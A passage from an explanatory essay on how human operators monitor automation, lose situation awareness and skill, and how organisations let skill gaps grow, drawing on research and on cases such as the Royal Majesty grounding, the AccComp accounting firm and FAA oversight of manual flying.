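Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise automation, raised a serious objection to much of this work. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes a passage from 2000 in which they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when poor system design may be at fault. Moray also argued that people who seldom check a reliable system may be doing the right thing. Checking takes time and attention that other tasks need, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers therefore have to show that the person checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure.

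How often they should have checked depends on the stakes. Suppose it takes one minute to check a transfer at the methanol plant, a check always catches a failure, and a missed failure causes 500 minutes of repair work. Before the update, when the controller fails once in 2,000 transfers, skipping a check adds an average of a quarter of a minute of repair work (500 ÷ 2,000), so an operator saves time by skipping it. After the update, skipping a check adds an average of two and a half minutes (500 ÷ 200), so the operator should check every transfer. But an operator who notices only one failure in five will estimate half a minute and keep skipping checks.

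This operator is complacent in the sense used here, because they monitor the controller less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant, but they are acting sensibly on what they have seen. If a missed failure instead destroyed the tank and 100,000 minutes of work, skipping a check would mean losing 50 minutes on average even before the update. Skipping checks would then have been a mistake from the beginning, despite the controller's excellent record.

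The example leaves out that an operator who never checks can't discover a change in the failure rate. It can therefore be worth checking some transfers even when the expected repair costs alone don't justify it.

The flight simulation only partly addresses the objection. Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so to be certain of catching them all, a participant would have had to check the gauges about 60 times in ten minutes. With the more reliable software, only two failures occurred in that time. A participant told to focus on the other tasks might reasonably have decided not to check that often.

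However, the participants who caught more failures did not do significantly worse at the joystick or fuel tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that these participants had not taken attention away from those tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at the other tasks. But a study of 24 people could easily miss a small drop in performance, and the extra effort may have been a burden in itself.

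Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated an optimal checking strategy for a flight simulation of this kind and compared it with earlier data. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the explanation. In their model, the best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. If that is right, the similar results of the two constant-reliability groups in the earlier experiment don't show that people failed to adapt to the automation's failure rate.

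More recent work has moved towards Moray's standard. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as sub-optimal monitoring of automation, so their definition requires some idea of optimal monitoring.

To answer the objection fully, researchers would have to calculate the best checking rate before the test, using the real failure rate, the time and effort a check takes, and the harm a missed failure would cause. They would then have to record how often people look, for example with eye tracking, because the number of failures people catch also depends on luck and on how visible the failures are. If people looked less often than the calculated rate, and could have looked more often without harming their other work, that would be good evidence of complacency.

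To show drift, researchers would have to repeat these measurements on the same operators over months. Ideally they would also change the system's failure rate partway through and record how long the operators took to adjust. They would need to test separately whether operators adjust faster when they are told about the change. If so, whoever updated the system without telling them would be at least partly to blame, which is close to Moray and Inagaki's view.

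## How do operators lose track of what a system is doing?

An operator can have the right skills and the right amount of trust in a system, and still not know what it is doing when they need to take over. Such an operator lacks situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perception, understanding and foresight.

In the methanol tank example, the controller keeps the pressure normal by opening the nitrogen valve further and further. An operator who sees the pressure and valve readings has reached the first level. They reach the second if they realise that the tank is probably leaking, and the third if they work out that the valve will hit its limit in ten minutes.

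People can manage one level and fail at the next. In a presentation on automation, Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a typical approach speed is only about 800 feet per minute. If so, the pilots may have known which digits they had entered but misunderstood what the autopilot would do with them.

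### Why watching is weaker than doing

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, give several reasons why automation might reduce operators' awareness of the system. Operators may monitor less closely and may take in information passively because they no longer have to act on it. The automation may also change the feedback they get.

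An operator who controls a tank's pressure by hand has to decide what a reading means before adjusting the valve. They also expect the pressure to respond in a certain way, so they soon find out if they have misunderstood something. An operator who only watches can look at the same reading without deciding what it means, and may never test their expectations.

Endsley and Kiris studied how operators lose track of a system by giving participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. The researchers varied how much control participants kept. When the expert system failed, participants who had kept less control had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide on their own. Those with intermediate levels of control kept more awareness than those under full automation.

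The researchers concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause. Their participants had no other task to do, so the result differs from the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found only in people who were busy with something else. But participants who handed over decisions also got less practice at making them, which could have slowed them down however well they understood the situation.

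### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) shows how a crew can look at a system regularly for a day and a half without learning what it is doing.

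The ship had left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not allow for the wind and current, which pushed the ship off its route by an average of half a mile an hour for about 34 hours.

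The GPS receiver chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters to indicate that it had lost the satellites. It stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officers did most of their work, and nobody had connected it to a loud external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not check for that mark. The autopilot's designers had expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop transmitting. The map on the console therefore kept showing the ship on course.

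The crew had several other ways to catch the error:

| Check | Why it did not expose the drift |
|---|---|
| Plotting the ship's position on a chart every hour | Officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver |
| An alarm for differences between the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate | Both now used dead reckoning with the same heading and speed, so they agreed |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It worked, but the officers did not deliberately compare it with GPS |
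| An alarm for shallow water | Its limit was at zero, the harbour setting, when it should have been at 3 metres |
| The master's visits to the bridge | The master looked at the chart and the map, which both relied on GPS |

The chart, the map and the silent alarm all depended on the same faulty position, so they seemed to confirm one another. Only Loran-C and the depth of the water were independent of it. The chief officer testified to having compared Loran-C with GPS twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

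On the last evening, the officers had more chances to notice that the ship was off course. The chief officer saw a radar target where the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes should have been, and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at eight o'clock, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that it had come into view, later explaining that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy.

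Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. Nantucket has radio towers with red lights, but they are normally too far away to be seen from the shipping lanes. Later the lookouts reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. A few minutes later, the ship veered suddenly and then ran aground. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

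By then, the main problem was understanding the facts. The second officer had heard the lookouts' reports but did not understand that they contradicted the map. The NTSB described the officers as "sailing the map display". The probable cause it gave included their over-reliance on the automation and the second officer's inaction, as well as poor equipment design and inadequate training by the cruise line.

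The officers had some reason to expect a more obvious warning. Earlier losses of the satellite signal had usually lasted a few minutes, made the map jump about and set off the alarm that compared positions. In February 1995, the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce these interruptions, and the crew complained about them much less. Unlike in those earlier failures, the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent when the cable came loose in June.

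The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had suggested automating the supervision as well. On the *Royal Majesty*, the alarm that did some of this supervision used the same heading and speed readings as the position it was supposed to check.

### Losing track within a shift and over years

Operators often lose awareness within a single shift. Someone who has been away from the console or busy with another task doesn't know what has changed, but a good briefing can bring them up to date. Bainbridge described operators who came in early to catch up by getting a feel for the process.

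A handover briefing can convey only what the outgoing operator knows and mentions. When the *Royal Majesty*'s watch changed at eight o'clock, the two officers discussed the ship's course, speed and position. The position was wrong, and the chief officer did not describe how they had identified the buoy, so the second officer began the watch with a mistaken understanding of the ship's situation.

Awareness can also decline over years if operators' mental models, their ideas of how a system works, fall out of date. Suppose the methanol plant's old controller switched itself off when a pressure sensor failed, but after an update it keeps running on an estimated pressure. An operator who learned the job on the old version will read the steady pressure correctly but wrongly take it as proof that the sensor works. A briefing from a colleague who also learned the old version won't help, but an explanation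 of the update and some practice with a failed sensor might.

There is little evidence for this slower loss. Neither Endsley and Kiris's experiment nor the others on degrees of automation discussed below covered years of updates. To observe the loss directly, researchers would have to ask the same operators to predict a system's behaviour before an update, after it and again some months later.

The *Royal Majesty* case is suggestive, but it doesn't show that gaps in operators' knowledge build up over time. According to the NTSB, the officers could handle the basic operation of the navigation equipment but lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. They had learned the system on the job, without a formal course or a test. Nothing indicates that they had once understood it better. The second officer had been with the cruise line for less than six weeks, so that officer's gap can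 hardly have built up over years on this ship.

The failure to cross-check is more plausibly a gap that built up over time. The second officer did not normally use Loran-C to verify GPS, and the master had no procedure that required it. The NTSB suggested that after years of reliable GPS, the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed two independent sources. Anyone who had watched them plot positions could have noticed that they weren't comparing the two, and doing so would probably have saved the ship. But without records of how earlier crews navigated, we can't tell whether the habit of cross-checking had faded or had never existed on this ship.

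### Does more automation make failures worse?

The navigation experiment bears on how much of a task designers should automate. If more automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse, designers may have to give up some routine performance to keep operators ready for failures. The psychologist Christopher Wickens called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

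In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided tasks into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages or did more of the work within a stage. Since few experiments reported the size of their effects, the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of +1 means an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always falls.

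| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently the outcomes moved in one direction, not how far they moved. A tau of −0.34 could reflect a delay of two seconds or two minutes. The benefit of automation in ordinary work is well supported, but its drawbacks are less certain. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no change in four and rose in two. One of those two was Endsley's own study with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

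The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments comparing systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose the action. The average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured this, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who still have to choose an action must keep working out what the information means.

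Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and critics doubted that the results would carry over to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't safely predict performance in a control room from general laboratory findings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their subsequent test of the trade-off with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room.

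Eight crews tested a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close. How the crews handled this fault did not differ significantly with the degree of automation, and their scores on a measure of awareness improved as automation increased. However, the operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

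Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their claim, because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improved ordinary work.

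The objection about the valve is strong but needs some care, since automation often goes wrong because something beneath it has failed. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot worked as programmed, but it was using bad positions. The operator's problem depends on whether the automation becomes misleading. The ship's officers had a map that was wrong, while the nuclear crews had an aid that still worked. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is therefore relevant to how people handle plant faults with a working aid, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the aid misleads them.

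Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness because it asked operators which readings were important, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) lists situation awareness among the mental states that are useful for modelling operators but hard to define precisely or measure directly. Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own reports deserved more weight, since the questions behind them addressed the trade-off most directly. But such reports show how the work felt, and the crews who felt out of the loop did not handle the fault measurably worse.

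Eight crews are also too few to rule out a substantial effect. If each crew works under both conditions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times as large as the standard deviation of that difference across crews. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion, saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory. But their data can't distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the question remains open for real workplaces, which is the more defensible position.

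Research on driving has also produced mixed findings. In some studies described by Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but in others they did not.

A decisive experiment would have professional crews work with different degrees of automation in a realistic simulator and measure their performance while everything works. Then the automated aid would fail, for example by recommending a wrong step or using false data without warning. In separate runs, only the plant would fail, so that researchers could tell the two situations apart. The researchers would also pause the simulation to ask the crews about current pressures and valve positions, a method covered in a later section.

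The main obstacle is that a crew can be surprised only once, so each crew should face a single failure with one degree of automation. The displays should be equally clear in every condition, because transparent automation can reduce the problems that follow a failure, according to a presentation hosted by NASA. Researchers would need about 26 crews for each of two degrees of automation to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between them. With three operators per crew, that is 156 people, so several plants would probably have to run the same test. The researchers would also have to agree beforehand on how much worse a crew's response must be to matter in a real control room, because otherwise both sides could again interpret a null result as support for their own view.

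## Why do organisations let the gaps grow?

Some of the gaps described so far would have been easy to find. Anyone on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge could have noticed that the officers weren't comparing GPS with Loran-C, and an airline can put a pilot in a simulator and switch the autopilot off. Yet gaps can go unrepaired for years. The people in charge may assume that nothing is wrong, they may have decided that the skill isn't worth maintaining, or they may give up a little practice at a time without anyone deciding how much to give up overall. An accounting firm that lost a skill and had to relearn it provides some evidence on each possibility.

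### The firm that forgot how to do its own work

When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over several years as depreciation. For a €100,000 machine, the company might write off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year and €25,000 on its tax return. An accountant then has to record the €15,000 difference. If nobody does, the mismatch grows each year and becomes hard to trace.

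*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm in Northern Europe, called AccComp in the paper, that did this work for other companies. It had nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers found its troubles by accident while studying how automation affects accountants in general. They then held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at its software supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms.

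AccComp's accountants did much of the depreciation work by hand until 2008, when the firm adopted specialised software. (An earlier paper on the same firm dates this to 2005.) The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. If the tax office was likely to query an item, the software also supplied the text of a reply.

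The accountants were legally responsible for these reports, but they stopped examining them. One pasted the software's replies into messages to the tax office without much thought. Another stopped paying attention during training on new tax rules, because the software would apply the rules anyway. An experienced colleague told the researchers that "there was no danger" because the software worked.

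In 2015, AccComp's managers decided to run all accounting on one general system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. They didn't realise how heavily the accountants relied on the old software. The accountants asked for certain features but could not list everything they needed, because they didn't know everything the old software did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes an interview in which one accountant recalled that the firm had left out a supposed luxury feature, which turned out to be the function that recorded the depreciation differences.

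AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the fixed-asset rules and teaching them to the others. That accountant disliked the decision and left soon after the change.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences since AccComp dropped the old software, an omission that lasted two years in all, according to the 2018 paper. The accountants could not fix the problem themselves, so AccComp had to call in consultants from the supplier whose software it had just dropped. They reconstructed the missing entries with a spreadsheet. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

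The accountants then had to relearn the job. They opened old client records in what remained of the software and used its figures to work out its method. They read its manual and the tax law, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. Managers ran workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to remove the software, the team's skills were clearly improving.

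### How relying on the software made it harder to stop

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the accountants' loss of skill as a set of feedback loops. The work was tedious and difficult. Accountants who pay attention to such work get better at it and gradually find it easier, but software makes it easier at once. With the burden gone, the accountants had little reason to follow the calculations, keep up with the law or examine the results. As their skill eroded, doing the work themselves would have become harder than before, so they had even more reason to leave it to the software.

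The last step of this loop is easiest to see after 2015. When the accountants struggled, they pleaded with managers to build the automatic functions into the new system. The managers refused at first because they thought accountants should have this knowledge themselves.

A second feedback loop involved managers. The software saved time, which the accountants used for other work, and no harm was visible. Managers therefore saw no need to enforce the firm's own measures for maintaining skills. Training was compulsory only for the accountant in charge of the rules, and nobody tested the others.

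Better explanations from the software would probably not have solved the problem, because AccComp already had good ones. An accountant could press a key to see how the software had handled an item, or extract a spreadsheet showing the calculation. The supplier also ran training seminars. The accountants rarely used the explanations, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that their availability may even have encouraged reliance, because people felt they could always look up the reasoning.

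The case meets the tests for an accumulated gap fairly well. The accountants could not do the work once the software was gone, so the gap existed beforehand, and it persisted while training was optional. It also contributed to the outcome, since an accountant who knew the work would probably have noticed that the differences were missing. Someone could also have known about the gap, because one theme in the interviews was that people had raised the possibility of skill erosion and nobody had acted on it. But this comes from memory, and no record from the time supports it.

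The rest of the case also depends on recollection. The first interviews took place in November 2016, after the trouble had started, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody measured their skill before, during or after the software's use. According to the 2018 paper, one of the four had not managed fixed assets before the software arrived, and so had never learned the manual work. There is also no comparison with firms that used the same software and kept up their skills, or with firms that lost the skill and never needed it again. The loops are a plausible account of what happened at AccComp, and accountants at two other firms found them convincing, but one case can't show how common they are.

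It is also unclear whether AccComp was wrong to let the skill fade. The accounting manager told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting are so thin that automation is the right choice. The software gave the firm years of cheap and accurate reports, but the firm also faced consultants' fees, retraining and what the manager called "excruciating times". The researchers did not add up the benefits or the drawbacks.

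### When a careful organisation keeps less skill

Gan and Gan show that an organisation can lose skill without being careless. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the checker occasionally fails. In each period, the organisation chooses how much to spend on practice and training to minimise the total of that spending and the expected harm from missed errors. It knows how fast skill fades and how often the checker fails.

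With the values Gan and Gan use, the share of errors caught is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + C} - 1.645\right)$$

*K* is the specialist skill people have kept up, and *C* is the information the checker adds, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The 0.25 stands for what people can detect without specialist training. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability, and 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so people reject one in 20 correct items.

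Suppose an organisation has a *K* of 0.48 and is considering training that would add one unit. With a weak checker (*C* = 2.25), the training would raise the share of errors caught from 53% to 64%. With a strong one (*C* = 16), it would raise it from 99.3% to 99.5%. The training would also help when the checker is down, raising detection from 21.5% to 37% in either case. But the checker works most of the time, and during that time training adds almost nothing for the organisation with the strong checker, so that organisation buys less of it.

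Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in how good their checkers were. Each had just gone a long time without a failure.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Specialist skill (*K*) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
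| Errors caught 5 periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught 10 periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Out of 1,000 errors, the organisation with the strong checker misses 7 while the checker works and 785 when it first fails. People without specialist training would miss 874. The organisation starts rebuilding its skill immediately, and after ten periods it is only about six percentage points behind the organisation with the weak checker. Most of the danger therefore comes at the start of a failure, before training has had time to work.

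The organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors overall. Over a long simulated history in which the checker is down in 20% of periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. During failures alone, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. An organisation that cares only about its average results would therefore be right to choose the strong checker and let the skill go, but one that must avoid a disaster even on its worst day would need to keep some skill in reserve, which a later section covers.

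The result depends on the assumption that people's skill adds information even while the checker works. If people instead never look at the work until the checker fails, their skill matters only on the days it fails, so its value doesn't depend on how accurate the checker is on other days. Making the checker fail less often would still make skill less valuable, but making it more accurate on the days it works would not.

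The model also treats skill and the checker as substitutes. Some tools make an expert more useful. A scan, for example, can show details that only a specialist can interpret, and a better tool of that kind could give an organisation reason to train people more. In Gan and Gan's equations, a better checker always reduces the value of skill if people may wrongly reject more than about 2.3% of correct work. If the limit on wrong rejections is stricter, skill and the checker can reinforce each other while detection is poor. Even then, improving the checker reduces training if untrained people and the checker can together catch at least half of the errors.

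So far, the organisation has borne all the harm from the errors it misses, but clients, patients or passengers often bear much of it. When Gan and Gan made the organisation with the medium checker bear only 30% of the harm, its skill fell from 2.46 to 0.57, and its detection rate at the start of a failure fell from 50% to 23%. A better checker and a smaller share of the harm can therefore have much the same effect, and an outsider who sees only the lack of practice can't tell which caused it.

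Gan and Gan chose the numbers in their simulations for illustration. Skill shrinks by 15% per period, a working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period, and failures last a little over eight periods on average. The model shows that a well-informed organisation could reasonably let its skill run down, but not that any real one has done so for this reason. Gan and Gan also assume that the organisation notices at once when the checker fails, and that errors are no more frequent while it is broken. If whatever breaks the checker also causes more errors, as a botched software update might, an organisation that planned for the same error rate would keep too little skill.

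The most doubtful assumption, at least for a firm like AccComp, is that the organisation knows how much skill it has.

### What nobody counted

In Gan and Gan's example, ordinary performance figures improve while staff lose skill. If managers replace the weak checker with the strong one, some years later detection has risen from 86.8% to 99.3%. The 21.5% figure won't appear in any report unless someone switches the checker off and tests the staff.

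US aviation shows that a gap can stay unmeasured even after the authorities recognise the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the country's airlines, found an increase in manual handling errors when it analysed flight data from normal operations, incidents and accidents. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, warned that constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to emphasise manual flying in training.

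Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Its auditors had visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and the FAA offices that oversaw them. They found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether the alert had made any difference. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis existed to confirm the figure.

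The airlines mostly didn't know either, as only two of the nine had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of their initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. That sounds like the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

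Pilots have to pass regular proficiency checks, but the rules allowed various levels of automation during them. A pilot who conducted the checks on the FAA's behalf said that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of making a mistake while being graded. A check flown this way is a poor test of how well the pilot flies without the autopilot.

Asking pilots how often they fly by hand doesn't reveal much about their skill. The auditors cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The group averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5 on manoeuvres flown on basic instruments, below the FAA's standard of 4.

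The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to practise manual flying. The FAA agreed, and pointed to a 2013 rule that would require airlines to include more manual flying in simulator training by 2019. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. They also asked for metrics for how well pilots monitor their aircraft. The FAA agreed to write guidance on pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as a basis for training. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, still consists of guidance and recommended practices.

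The audit shows that the regulator could not have known whether pilots' skills had declined, though none of this proves that they had. The studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and Hoermann found that the amount of recent practice is one of the better predictors of manual flying skill. Modern aircraft already record when the autopilot is on, so airlines could have counted hours of manual flight much more easily than they could have tested thousands of pilots.

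### Many small savings

Some airlines discouraged manual flying as a matter of policy, but pilots probably also lost practice through changes made for other reasons. Airlines have to use the autopilot at high altitude, where aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Precise satellite-guided routes save fuel and let more aircraft use the same airspace, and by the time of the audit the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 automated procedures. Seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of such arrival routes between 2010 and 2013.

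*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a general account of how this happens. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described work as taking place inside three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first goes bankrupt. Crossing the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes operations unsafe.

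People have a good deal of freedom within these boundaries, and they keep trying slightly different ways of working. These variations go in all directions, but managers favour those that save money and staff favour those that save effort. Both pressures push the organisation away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Safety campaigns push back, but the pressures to save money and effort are there every day.

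Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew all made decisions that reduced its margin of safety. They worked in different places and at different times, and each was trying to save money or time in their own part of the operation. None of them could see how much of the margin the others had already used up, and eventually one mistake by one person was enough to sink the ship.

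He wrote about working practices in general, not skill, but skill fits the pattern well. A training manager who shortens a simulator session saves money this month, and a pilot who leaves the autopilot on saves effort today. Neither has done anything dangerous. Skill fades slowly after practice is cut, so they may see no bad result that would make them reconsider. They also can't see the safety boundary, because nobody knows how much skill an emergency will require until one happens.

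Rasmussen argued that the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge followed this pattern and were not coincidences of independent failures. His evidence came from accidents. Companies that came under the same pressure but never had a disaster don't leave court reports, so his cases don't show how often drift leads to an accident, or how often organisations notice it and pull back. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports computer simulations that reproduce the drift he described. They confirm that his account is internally consistent, but because they are built on his assumptions, they are not independent evidence that real organisations behave this way.

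### How to tell the explanations apart

Organisations that fit the accounts of Rinta-Kahila, Gan and Gan, or Rasmussen can look the same from outside, with good results, little practice and no tests. The accounts differ in what people know and in what would make them change course.

| | Complacency | Rational underinvestment | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people know | They assume that skills are fine | They know roughly what they have lost and accept it | They know their own small savings but not the total |
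| What happens to practice | It lapses even where it is cheap and failure would be costly | It falls when the checker improves and rises before a planned shutdown | It shrinks in small steps, mostly where money or time is short |
| What would bring it back | Seeing poor results from a test without the automation | Having to pay for more of the harm | Time and money that managers can't use for anything else |

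Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "complacency" to mean not just poor monitoring but a general lack of concern, including about one's own abilities and, in managers, about the skills of their staff. Moray's objection from the debate about monitoring applies to managers too. Managers who let a skill fade were complacent only if they did less to preserve it than the risks and costs justified.

AccComp's managers were probably complacent about their accountants' loss of skill. They chose the date on which the software would be removed, so they can't have failed to prepare because they thought its loss was unlikely. If they had knowingly let the skill lapse, they would have retrained the accountants first, or at least asked the supplier for a list of everything the software did. They did neither until the errors came to light, and the head of the unit was surprised by how little the accountants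 knew. The original decision to automate may still have been sensible. Drift may also have played a part, given the thin margins, but it isn't clear from the interviews whether training fell away gradually or was never well attended.

The aviation documents suggest a different explanation. The FAA had reported on how crews deal with automation as early as 1996 and warned about manual flying in 2013, so it almost certainly knew of the danger. The two airlines that discouraged manual flying did so deliberately, but the audit doesn't record whether they had considered the loss of skill. The spread of the new routes and the behaviour of the candidates who switched on the autopilot during their checks look more like drift. Showing drift would require a series of figures for how much pilots flew by hand, and there isn't one. Without such measurements, the regulator couldn't see any gap, and no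 one can now reconstruct how it formed.

Underinvestment is the hardest of the three to recognise in records like these because it can look like the other two. A department that saves money on training while another department pays for the accidents is in the same position as Gan and Gan's organisation that bears only 30% of the harm. So is a manager who expects to change jobs before anything goes wrong. Each may be making a reasonable choice for themselves, but together their choices look like drift. Even deciding not to test people can be rational if the test costs more than its result is likely to be worth.

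Gan and Gan suggest an experiment that could tell us more. Teams would get a new checking tool in random order, and researchers would track how much they practise and how well they detect errors without the tool. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get training to replace the practice they lost. This would show whether a better tool reduces skill by reducing practice, but finding that effect wouldn't distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict that it could happen.

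To distinguish between ignorance, underinvestment and drift, researchers would have to change other things as well. They could tell some teams how well they had done without the tool, charge other teams' budgets for a larger share of the cost of missed errors, and give a third group protected hours for practice, with no new information and no change in who pays. If only the teams told their results went back to practising, ignorance was a large part of the problem, though those teams might have chosen sensibly had they known. If only the teams charged more did so, that would suggest underinvestment, and if only the teams given protected hours did, that would suggest drift.

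The experiment would need to last long enough for skills to fade and budgets to tighten, which could take years. The teams would also need to stay under their normal pressure to save time and money. If managers relaxed that pressure because researchers were watching, drift might not occur during the experiment even if it was common elsewhere.

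## What do industrial accidents show?

An accident sometimes shows how well operators can work without automation when their organisation has never tested this. Investigators reconstruct the event second by second and can demand training records and incident reports that outsiders would otherwise never see. Three well-known cases are the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009, an oil pipeline rupture in Michigan in 2010 and a refinery explosion in Texas in 2005. Operators were badly prepared in all three, but only the Air France case provides good evidence that automation was part of the reason.

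### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

Two copilots were flying through cloud at 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls changed to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

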